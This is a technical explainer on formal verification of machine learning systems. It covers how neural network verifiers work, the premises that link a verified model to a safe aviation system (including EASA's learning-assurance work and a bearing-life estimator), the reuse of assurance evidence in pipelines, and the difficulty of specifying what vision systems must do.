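# Formal verification of machine learning systems beyond the trained model: vision, data quality, inference models and explanations

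## What a neural network verifier proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers already rely on it for some conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes two tools used in avionics. One checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors, and the other is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the binaries it produces behave as their source code does. Verification of machine learning is more recent. Pulina and Tacchella published the first method for neural networks in 2010, and their case study was a network with three hidden neurons.

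Nearly all existing proofs about machine learning systems concern the trained network. Someone might also want proofs about the data and the code that prepares it, the training run, the implementation that runs on the target hardware, and, in some systems, the explanation that accompanies each output.

### Networks, specifications and the three answers

In a proof, a neural network is a function f from one list of numbers to another. Each hidden layer takes the values v from the previous layer, computes Wv + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants, and then applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training sets W and b, after which the function is fixed. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*,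 writes a small network as a program made up of multiplications by constants, additions and one "if" per neuron, with no loops.

A specification, the statement to be proved, consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for each of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) supplies the field's standard example, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of more than 2 GB with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 MB. Each network takes the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict". The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In one specification, the input set is a range of situations with the intruder directly ahead, and the output condition is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest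 score. Earlier certification work on such systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but because the inputs are continuous, no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory at an untested input.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. It returns one of three answers, which are proved, refuted (with a counterexample, an input whose output violates the specification), or unknown, which includes running out of time. Katz and colleagues got all three. They proved the head-on specification for all 42 networks they tried. They proved a specification about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, but the verifier timed out on 4. Another specification, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is far off, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that this behaviour was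 acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The fault was therefore in the specification, and a verifier cannot detect that kind of fault because it only checks the network against the specification it is given.

The annual competition for these tools uses the same three answers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines an instance as a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. The specification file describes the violation, so "unsatisfiable" means that the property holds. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply the input that causes it, because the organisers can check that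 input by running the network on it, although floating-point rounding makes this awkward for borderline cases.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Rice's theorem implies that no fully automatic tool can be both sound and complete for software in general. A tool can be both for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because each network has finitely many neurons and each ReLU has two cases.

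### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one of the two ReLUs is positive at a time, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its largest value is 1. The specification "y is at most 1.5 for every input in the square" is therefore true, with a margin of 0.5.

The simplest verification method is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network by a range and pushes the ranges forward:

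- x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1], so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie in [−1, 1].
- ReLU cuts off the negative part, so each term lies in [0, 1].
- The sum therefore lies in [0, 2].

Since the upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, the method cannot prove the specification. It has not refuted it either, because no input produces 2. The first ReLU reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1), but the interval sum adds the two maxima as though a single input could produce both. The method is sound because the range [0, 2] contains every true output, but it is incomplete because the range also contains values that no input produces.

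Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then x₁ − x₂ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ − x₁ lies in [−1, 0], so the second ReLU is 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. The case x₁ ≤ x₂ is symmetric. The two cases cover the whole square and y is at most 1 in both, so the specification holds. In a larger network, some cases stay undecided, and the verifier splits those again until it has proved every case or found a counterexample.

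A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of x₁ lets plain intervals give y ≤ 1.5 in each half, which is just enough. Halving both input ranges gives y ≤ 1 in each of the four squares. This method suits networks with few inputs, like the five of ACAS Xu, but an image with thousands of pixels can produce too many pieces to check. Bunel and colleagues built a single framework that covers both kinds of splitting. Urban and Miné report that a version that chooses carefully which input to split solved as many problems on the ACAS Xu networks as Reluplex in about a hundredth of the time.

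The other way to improve matters is to compute better bounds in the first place. If z ranges over [a, b] with a negative and b positive, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a) / (b − a).

In the example a = −1 and b = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. Applying it to both terms gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1. The inputs cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any split. Plain intervals cannot do this because they reduce x₁ − x₂ to a pair of numbers before the two terms are added.

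The example suits this method well, but the method also tightens the bounds in less tidy networks. Urban works through one with two inputs in [0, 1] and two output scores. Intervals put the first score in [0, 10] and the second in [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which score is higher. Writing each neuron's value as a formula in the inputs shrinks the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], so the first score is higher for every input. Urban then adds another layer, which contains a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative, and the formulas alone give overlapping ranges again, [−1, 4] and [0, 1]. Adding straight-line bounds on that ReLU changes the ranges to [2, 5] and [0, 1], which proves that the first score is always higher.

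The current state of the art combines this kind of bound propagation with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent. It also uses the condition that defines each case when computing the bounds, much as x₁ ≥ x₂ was used above.

### Solvers, and why exact answers are expensive

A second family of methods passes the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. The verifier encodes the input constraints, the equations of every layer, and the negation of the desired output condition, and the solver checks whether any assignment of numbers satisfies them all. Such an assignment is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

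Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical reasoning about "and" and "or" with arithmetic. A ReLU with input z is an "or": either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. Choosing one case for every ReLU leaves a linear problem, which is easy to solve. But n ReLUs allow 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

Reluplex postpones choosing between a ReLU's two cases. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints, by letting a ReLU's input and output temporarily disagree, then repairs the disagreements one by one. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest had only one possible case. On eight simple test problems, with a limit of four hours each, two off-the-shelf SMT solvers solved none and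 two others solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds. Its harder proofs took far longer, about 50 hours for one property of one network. Later tools are much faster, and Urban and Miné cite one that completes all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on a laptop.

Mixed-integer linear programming uses a yes-or-no variable where SMT uses an "or". Let z lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, let r stand for ReLU(z), and let d be either 0 or 1. The constraints are

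r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d, r ≤ z − l(1 − d).

The second and fourth constraints force r = z when d = 1, and the first and third force r = 0 when d = 0. The solver then maximises or minimises the output over all inputs and all choices of d. The two-input network above needs two such variables, and its maximum output is exactly 1. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the upper limit on r becomes exactly the straight line of the previous example, so the method is closely related to bound propagation. Good bounds also reduce the number of variables, since a ReLU whose input provably stays on one side of 0 needs no d. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, which Urban and Miné summarise, solving time correlated far more closely with the number of ReLUs that the bounds had left undecided than with the total number of ReLUs.

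None of this cleverness removes the worst case. Katz and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on inputs and outputs. One half of the claim is easy, because anyone who has such an input can hand it over and a single pass through the network checks it. The other half turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about networks. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Make each variable a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write a negated variable as 1 − x. A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

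1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs of all n clauses and ask whether the sum can equal n. A method that answered this quickly for every network would solve 3-SAT quickly too, and nobody has found a way to do that.

The printed proof has a gap. Network inputs range over an interval, so the construction must also force each one to be 0 or 1, or very close. The appendix tries to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for some tiny ε, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets the requirement. The theorem still holds if the constraint is replaced with x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, which only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy within [0, 1].

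NP-completeness describes the hardest networks, and many practical ones are easier to verify, but it does mean that designers of verifiers have to choose between completeness and speed. Urban and Miné reported in 2021 that complete methods generally took hours on networks of hundreds or thousands of neurons, while incomplete methods took minutes at most on networks of thousands but returned "unknown" more often. Branch and bound can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how long it runs, though large image networks remain a separate difficulty.

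### Local robustness and global properties

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness, or stability. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius δ if

for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ δ in each coordinate i, f gives x the same label as x₀.

For a classifier, the specification is a small box around x₀ and the requirement that every input in the box gets the same class as x₀. For a numerical output, the requirement is instead that f(x) stays within a set tolerance of f(x₀). Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one ACAS Xu network. For the first, they found a counterexample at radius δ = 0.05 and a proof at δ = 0.025, so the largest radius at which the requirement holds lies between those values. For the fifth, they found proofs at every radius they tried, but the proof took 6 seconds at the smallest radius, 0.01, and about four hours at the largest,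 0.1.

Local robustness is convenient to specify because nobody needs to say what the right answer is. For the same reason, proving it doesn't show that the network's answers are right, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. A proof at x₀ also doesn't cover inputs outside the box.

A global property covers the whole input range. A typical example is monotonicity, which requires that the output never fall (or never rise) when one chosen input rises and the others stay fixed. In the non-decreasing case, f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x and x′ that agree except that xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ. Local robustness does not imply monotonicity, as the two-input network shows. If neither input moves by more than δ, y moves by at most 2δ, so the network is locally robust everywhere with a tolerance of 2δ. But it is not monotone in x₁, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises y from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 0 and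 lowers y from 1 to 0 when x₂ = 1.

Monotonicity compares two runs of the network, so the verifier has to reason about two copies, with twice as many ReLUs and no small input region to bound their values. Katz and colleagues tried this approach for a global form of robustness, but it worked only on small networks. Vidot and colleagues later used mixed-integer programming to check monotonicity for an avionics network. They divided the input range into pairs of regions and sorted the pairs by whether the property holds, fails throughout or fails in part. That map may be more useful to a safety engineer than a single yes or no. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, could not express a property that applies the same network more than once, but the version released in 2026 allows several network declarations.

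### Which parts of the system have proofs

Robustness and monotonicity are both properties of a finished network. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that most formal methods for machine learning checked finished models, and only a few addressed data preparation or training. The only training methods they found were for robust training, which adjusts the learning process so that the resulting model resists small input changes. For data preparation, they found only two analyses. One, published by Urban and Müller, detects input data that a program never uses, and the other, unpublished, infers a program's assumptions about its data.

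That finding is five years old, so it needs checking against newer work. In a systematic review from February 2026, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa searched four publishers' libraries for work from 2020 to mid-2025, found 916 papers and kept 46. They sort these into eight categories of method, from reachability analysis to run-time monitoring, none of which is data preparation. Nearly all the studies apply formal methods after training. The two exceptions they name both concern reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error and a proof can restrict what it tries. Their summaries suggest a third exception, a study by Adelt and colleagues that uses statistical model checking both during and after training.

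The review is weaker evidence about data preparation. Newcomb and Ochoa required each paper to contain a term such as "safety-critical" as well as "testing" or "traditional verification", and they left out preprints that had not been peer reviewed. That search could easily miss a proof about a data-cleaning script, because people seldom think of such scripts as safety-critical. The review also deliberately excludes explainability, so the absence of proved explanations from it is no evidence that none exist.

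## From a verified model to a safe system: the premises in between

A proof about a trained network is one step in arguing that the system containing it is safe in use. The argument requires at least six further premises. Some are mathematical claims that someone could prove, some are statistical claims, and some are judgements.

Aviation has had particular reason to spell this argument out, because an authority must approve safety-related equipment before it flies. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace completed ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), a joint study to find out where formal methods could supply evidence for approval. EASA describes the test case as a deep-learning estimator of the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its output on the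 ground.

### Six premises

Suppose someone has proved the following about such an estimator f, which turns a list of sensor readings x into a number of hours:

for every x in X, f(x) ≤ 50,

where X is a set of readings that indicate heavy wear. The hoped-for conclusion is that no worn bearing stays in service because the estimate was too high. The table lists what else has to be true.

| Premise | What it means for the bearing | Kind of claim |
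| --- | --- | --- |
| The operational design domain covers real use | Aircraft fly only in the conditions, and with the bearings, that the developers listed | Judgement at first, statistics once service records exist |
| The data represent that domain | Bearings in the data wear the way bearings in service do | Statistical |
| Data preparation did what the engineers intended | The scripts scaled, cut and labelled the recordings correctly | Mathematical, once someone has written down what "correctly" means |
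| The specification captures the intended function | 50 hours is a low enough estimate for these readings | Judgement |
| The inference model keeps the proved property | The version on the maintenance computer also stays at or below 50 | Mathematical |
| People and other components use the output correctly | Someone replaces the bearing in time | Mathematical for software, experiment and judgement for people |

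The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions under which the machine learning component must work. For a bearing, it might include shaft speeds, temperatures, lubricants and the sensor faults that the estimator should tolerate. Engineers have to judge which conditions to include, and service records can later show how often real conditions fall outside the ODD. If n independent flights all stay inside, then with 95% confidence the probability p of leaving the ODD on a given flight satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, so p is at most about 3/n. For three thousand such flights, that limit is about one in a thousand. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours, which is too low to demonstrate by counting flights.

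The ODD also has to match X. An ODD describes real-world conditions, in units such as degrees and revolutions per minute, while X is a set of lists of numbers. Translating the ODD into X is easy when the inputs are a few physical quantities with known limits, and much harder when they are pixels.

The data matter even when a network has been verified. A proof covers every input in X, however rare, but most of what the network does lies outside any proved property, so confidence in its accuracy rests on test data. Many specifications also depend directly on the data. Local robustness, for example, concerns small boxes around particular data points, so if those points are unlike the inputs in service, the boxes are in the wrong places. Both uses require a representative data set, and whether a data set is representative is a statistical question.

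Data preparation is ordinary software, so a claim about what it computes is a mathematical claim, as it is for any other program. Errors in it are hard to detect by examining the network. If a script shifts every label by ten hours, the network learns to predict every bearing's life ten hours wrong, and it can still pass every stability proof. Some of the same code usually also runs in service, where a fault changes the inputs that reach the network.

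People must judge whether a specification captures the intended function, and omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. When an intruder flew in the same direction and was closer than 2,750 metres, the network always turned the aircraft away, as the engineers expected. It did not do so when an intruder approached head-on at the minimum distance. A correct proof covering only the same-direction case would have missed this dangerous behaviour.

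The inference model is the implementation that runs on the target hardware. It can differ from the trained model in its arithmetic, its libraries and sometimes its weights, so someone has to show that the property proved for the trained model still holds after conversion.

Correct use of the output depends on what receives it. If the receiver is software, engineers can specify and check the interface and design the system to depend less on the network. Cofer presents a collision avoidance demonstration that uses such a design. A network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a flight path, other components predicted and assessed both paths, and a selector could switch to the backup. The demonstrations included a run with a deliberately defective network. With this design, the safety argument can rely on a weaker property of the network and stronger properties of the monitor, the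 selector and the backup. These components are easier to verify than the network because people wrote them.

If a person receives the model's output, no theorem guarantees how they will use it. A mechanic who has seen several false alarms may ignore a true one, and another may treat an estimate of "50 hours" as exact. Experiments with users can measure such habits, and training can change them.

The proof also assumes that the verifier has no bug that could make its answer wrong. In the regular track of the 2026 competition for these tools, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one wrong answer, or one violation reported without a valid counterexample, for 8 of the 13 entrants. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 and solved 2,637 instances. One of the competition's benchmarks turns logical formulas with known answers into networks to catch such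 bugs. In the longer term, the organisers want to require every "property holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Conventional avionics software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one arm from requirements to design to code, then up the other, testing the result against each level in turn. Each piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and the tests must exercise the whole structure of the code, so that no code is left unexplained.

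Cofer argues that both checks lose their value for neural networks. A single weight does not correspond to any requirement, so there is nothing to trace. Structural coverage is too easy to achieve, because a few inputs can exercise all of a network's code without revealing an unintended behaviour or a gap in the training data. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, attribute the difficulty to the traditional assumption in formal methods that engineers determine what a system does by how they design and build it. The design of a machine learning system determines how it learns, but what it learns also depends on the data.

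EASA's answer is "learning assurance", the evidence that a learned component was developed and checked rigorously enough for its use. The process is W-shaped, with two Vs in a row. The first V runs down from requirements through the ODD and the data to training, then back up to verification of the trained model. The second runs down to the implementation of the inference model, then back up to verification of the integrated component on its target hardware. EASA studied the process in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine learning for aircraft. According to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the two projects had covered every step by May 2021.

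Most of the six premises correspond to stages of the W. On the first descent, engineers define the ODD, collect data to match it and prepare those data. They use a neural network verifier at the middle peak, and on the final ascent they show that the inference model has kept the proved properties. Correct use by people lies mostly outside the W. EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers it in a separate chapter on human factors, which includes explanations for users, teamwork between people and AI, and error management.

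The vocabulary of certification can mislead readers of verification papers. Cofer sorts unintended behaviour into problems of generalisation (new inputs inside the operational design domain, or ODD, but between the training points), stability (small disturbances around training points) and robustness (inputs near the boundary of the ODD). What verification researchers call local robustness is stability in this scheme, so proving it gives no evidence about how the system behaves in extreme temperatures or when sensors fail.

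### The bearing-life estimator

The estimator is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of its input. It takes a window of successive measurements from several sensors and outputs a number of hours. Collins submitted three versions to the verification competition, with different numbers of filters and different input sizes. All three use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022) (2022)* lists them with between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, compared with 300 for an ACAS Xu network and 13.6 million for the largest image classifier in the same competition.

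Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned two requirements, stability and monotonicity, into formal properties. The stability property disturbs only some of the inputs. Choose a window x₀ from the test data, a set S of inputs to disturb, and a size δ for the disturbance. The requirement is then

|f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε

for every x that equals x₀ outside S and differs from it by at most δ in each input inside S. In the competition's version, S contains between 2 and 16 inputs and the disturbance is between 5% and 40%.

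Monotonicity reflects how bearings wear. If a damage indicator is higher and everything else is the same, the bearing's predicted remaining life should not be longer. The competition's version again starts from a recorded point and considers shifts of between 5% and 20% in one direction. For an indicator that rises with wear, the requirement is f(x₀ + s) ≤ f(x₀) for every permitted upward shift s.

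Checking the property from a recorded point x₀ requires only one copy of the network, whereas checking global monotonicity requires two. Running the network once gives f(x₀), which then serves as an upper limit on the output. However, this local property is weaker than monotonicity. If the estimate goes from 100 hours to 80 and back up to 90 as the damage indicator rises, the local property holds because no later value exceeds the starting 100, but the estimate is not monotone.

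A network that always returned 500 hours would satisfy both stability and monotonicity. The benchmark's third kind of property, the "if-then" property, helps to exclude such a network by requiring the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in certain ranges, as in the 50-hour example above. Someone with engineering knowledge has to supply these ranges, whereas the other two kinds of property can be generated automatically around test points.

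In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) had to show that an estimator is stable and monotone everywhere. They replaced this global requirement with local properties, defined for the points of the test data set, and checked those. This let them use existing tools, but the local properties cover only a finite set of boxes in the input space, which leaves gaps. Suppose 16 inputs each range from 0 to 1 and each proof covers a box 0.2 wide in every direction. Filling the whole space then takes 5¹⁶ boxes, about 150 billion, compared with 25 for two inputs.

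Real bearings produce only a small part of that space, so the gaps may not matter. To see what would establish this, suppose that at every test point x₀, a proof shows that inputs within δ + r of x₀ change the estimate by at most ε. Take any input x within r of a test point x₀, and any x′ within δ of x. Both lie within δ + r of x₀, so f(x) and f(x′) each differ from f(x₀) by at most ε, and from each other by at most 2ε. Stability with tolerance 2ε therefore holds at every input within r of a test point, including untested inputs. This covers the inputs met in service only if they lie that close to the test data, which is again the premise about representative data.

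This argument needs proofs in which all the inputs vary together. The competition's specifications would not support it as they stand, because the stability specifications vary at most 16 inputs. Kirov and colleagues left both empirical evidence for their reduction and analytical bounds on its error to future work.

They wrote the local properties as linear constraints for an existing verifier and checked them by combining two methods. Abstract interpretation, which includes interval bound propagation, can prove that a property holds. Falsification by simulation runs the network on many inputs from the box and looks for a violation, which would refute the property. Together the methods settle more cases than either would alone.

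Kirov and colleagues report that their numerical results confirm the approach is applicable. In its summary, EASA is similarly positive about stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it lists scalability as the main challenge and calls for more research on models with many inputs. The result is modest for networks of this size. The developers tested their own estimator, in a maintenance role where a person can still inspect the bearing. They also reduced the global properties to local ones so that the tools could handle them efficiently. The networks remain useful as a public test, and Ladner and colleagues list them among the 2026 benchmarks.

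ForMuLA also examined the quality of the bearing data. Although the study was designed to demonstrate formal methods, it used statistical methods for this part, according to Cofer's outline of the project.

### Where the rules stand

EASA is still moving from guidance to rules. Its concept paper, first issued in December 2021 and now in its second issue, covers Level 1 applications, which assist a person, and Level 2 applications, in which a person and an AI system work as a team. EASA states that the paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, though applicants can use it until formal rules exist. For some objectives, it lists "anticipated means of compliance", methods EASA expects to accept as showing that an applicant has met the objective.

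According to Cofer, one of ForMuLA's aims was to propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for a set of objectives. EASA says that the project identified a subset of methods as efficient for that purpose. An applicant may therefore offer a proof of stability as evidence, but is not required to.

EASA also ran a larger research project, MLEAP, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. It covered representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and robustness. According to EASA, the partners proposed a generic development pipeline as a practical version of the W-shaped process, and their early findings went into the second issue of the concept paper.

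The first formal proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA does not mention any particular verification technique in its summary. EASA plans a second proposal, and the framework is meant to allow AI into more areas of aviation later.

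Detailed engineering practice will be covered by an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is preparing. The concept paper lists the committee's work among the sources EASA will use to complete its means of compliance. The target publication date has moved through 2026, so applicants should check whether the final text is out before relying on it. Cofer's 2023 outline of the draft, then numbered AS6983, follows the W. Developers define the ODD and the data, train the model, and show that the trained model has no unintended behaviour. They then implement the inference model by traditional methods and show that it has kept the trained model's properties.

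For first approvals of functions whose failure would be minor, Cofer suggested treating the network as a black box and testing it against its requirements. For the most critical functions, he would accept only networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, which excludes images. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, traditional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Cofer concluded that complex networks could not yet meet these objectives. Verifiers have become faster since 2023, but this does not solve the problem of specifying what an image should contain.

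The US Federal Aviation Administration does the opposite by first working out what evidence is necessary for individual applications and leaving broader standards for later.

### A proof about a model of the world

One objection to formal verification is that a proof covers only a mathematical function and a set of numbers, while safety also depends on physical parts, weather and people. If a sensor works loose, or a new lubricant changes how a bearing vibrates, the estimate may be badly wrong even though the theorem about f is still true. People may also take "verified" as a claim about the aircraft and relax checks that the proof did not replace.

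The objection is correct about what a proof covers. The usual reply is that a proof still removes one source of doubt completely, and a simple inequality makes the reply precise. Whenever the system produces a harmful output, at least one of four things has happened, so

P(harm) ≤ P(the input is outside X) + P(the running system's output differs from f's) + P(the input is in X and f violates the specification) + P(f meets the specification and harm follows anyway).

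A proof sets the third term to zero, whereas testing can only make it small. If none of the 1.5 million simulated encounters in the earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance failed, the 3/n rule would bound that term at about two in a million. That bound would assume that the simulated encounters are independent and occur in the same proportions as real ones. The proof needs neither assumption, so it also covers rare inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker.

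How much this helps depends on the other terms. If real inputs fall outside X once in a thousand flights, reducing the third term from two in a million to zero barely changes the total. Work on the ODD or on a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs would help more. But if the system has five inputs with known physical limits, X can cover everything the sensors can report, and the first term almost disappears too. The reply is therefore strong for a small collision avoidance network and weak for a camera system whose specification covers only tiny changes to a few hundred images.

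The inequality leaves out the value of failed proofs. The head-on case in the Boeing analysis, for example, was a fault that engineers could reproduce and discuss. Writing a specification also forces a team to state X explicitly, which lets other people compare it with the conditions in which the equipment will operate.

### When a change makes the evidence out of date

Even a sound argument holds only for the version of the system it was made for. Suppose the preparation code divides a vibration reading by 10 before passing it to the network, and a proof covers scaled values from 0.5 to 0.6, which correspond to readings from 5 to 6. If somebody changes the divisor to 20, the network and the specification file stay the same and the proof is still valid, but it now covers readings from 10 to 12, leaving no evidence about readings from 5 to 6. A check that compares only the network and the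 specification with their previous versions will not detect this change.

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) sets out when the stored result of a check can be reused for a new release. It covers checks in general, such as fairness tests and performance evaluations, rather than formal proofs. Each check has a list of declared dependencies, which are the data, code and settings that its result depends on. A stored result is valid for a new release if every declared dependency is identical to the version the check used, and the result is a pass from an authorised signer, has not expired, and matches the current rules for the check and the intended deployment.

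These conditions are enough only if the list of dependencies is complete. Write D for the declared dependencies of a check and D* for everything that can actually change its result. Reusing valid results leads to the same release decision as repeating every check if each check is deterministic, its D contains its D*, and the dependencies have reliable version records. If something in D* is missing from D, such as the divisor in the vibration example, it can change while the stored result still looks valid.

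Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate that enforces the conditions and tested it against nine faults and manipulations, including edited records, results from another deployment and an undeclared dependency. The gate stopped eight, missing only the undeclared dependency, which two other gates also missed. One of these checked only for signed, passing results under the current policy and stopped three of the nine. The other accepted whatever checks the scheduler selected and stopped one.

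To find out how common that fault is, the researchers replayed 38,083 changes in 714 public machine learning pipelines that used Data Version Control, a tool that reruns a stage only if one of its declared dependencies has changed. This rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs. But in 3.3% of changes, the tool reused at least one result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the pipelines had this problem at some point. Stages that evaluate the model, which produce the evidence for a release decision, were the worst affected, with 4.9% of their reused results out of date.

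The researchers examined 40 of these cases by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36, but the change had plausibly altered the result in only 14. This suggests that about 1.2% of all changes led to the reuse of a result that was probably wrong. The researchers tried to confirm this by rerunning old stages, but only three of 40 sampled cases ran to completion with repeatable results, and the output had changed in one of those. Public repositories may also be less carefully maintained than industrial ones, but the analysis missed files that a program opens through a computed path, so the true number of undeclared dependencies is probably higher.

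One example is the pipeline that the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes, which produces initial property values for homes. In January 2024 a developer corrected a line of the evaluation script that had set an upper limit on estimated values instead of a lower one. The line affects the statistics that show whether the valuations are uniform and fair. Because the script was not among the declared dependencies, the tool would have kept the old statistics. Of 264 changes before August 2024, 83 would have caused the tool to reuse an outdated result. The maintainers then declared the scripts, and the replay found no such case in the next 141 changes.

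When the researchers used a program to find the code each stage imports and add it to the declared dependencies, outdated reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of changes, while the share of stages that had to run rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. Rerunning a random sample of reused stages worked less well. With a 10% sample, an undeclared dependency that matters in ten successive releases has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of going undetected. For a formal proof, the corresponding list of dependencies would include the weights, the specification, the preparation code, the conversion to the inference model and the version of the verifier. If the specification consists of boxes around test points, as it does for the bearing estimator, the list would also include the test data.

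## Saying what a vision system must do

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so an engineer can describe a set of situations by giving a minimum and a maximum for each. Nothing that simple works for a camera. Suppose a network f must report a runway whenever one is in view. Let s be the state of the world (for example, the aircraft's position relative to the runway), and let C(s) be the set of all images the camera could take in that state, in any light or weather. The requirement is then

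for every s with a runway in view and every x in C(s), f(x) = "runway".

To prove this, a verifier needs C(s) as constraints on pixel values, and nobody knows how to write those. A definition such as "a grey strip with white markings" fails because snow hides the markings, wet tarmac reflects the sky, and many roads fit the description. Engineers train a network to find runways because they can't define one in pixels, and so can't write an ordinary program for the task.

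In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. (Sydney Katz led this work; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) They could easily set limits on the aircraft's position and heading, but not on the images its camera would take. Cofer also names requirements, along with size, as a reason perception networks are the hardest to verify. Researchers have therefore replaced C(s) with things they can write down, and the value of a proof depends heavily on the replacement.

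### Small changes to every pixel

The most common replacement is local robustness, which requires the system's output to stay the same for every image within a pixel distance δ of a photograph that someone has labelled as showing a runway. The person's label stands in for the missing definition. A proof covers every pattern of changes up to δ, including those an attacker designs.

But pixel neighbourhoods handle ordinary changes badly. An 8-bit image has grey levels from 0 to 255, which networks usually receive as numbers between 0 and 1. Brightening the image by 25 levels is harmless to a human viewer, but it changes each pixel by 25/255, or about 0.098. Researchers who verify classifiers of colour photographs commonly use radii between 1/255 and 8/255, so even the largest radius covers only about a third of this change.

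Widening δ to 0.098 doesn't solve this. Suppose a detector reports a painted line if x₁ − x₂ > 0, where x₁ is a pixel on the line and x₂ is a pixel beside it. In the photograph, x₁ = 0.60 and x₂ = 0.45. Brightening raises both by 0.098, so the difference stays at 0.15 and the detector still works. But the neighbourhood also contains the image with x₁ = 0.502 and x₂ = 0.548, where the detector fails. A verifier would correctly refute the specification with a counterexample that no uniform change in brightness can produce.

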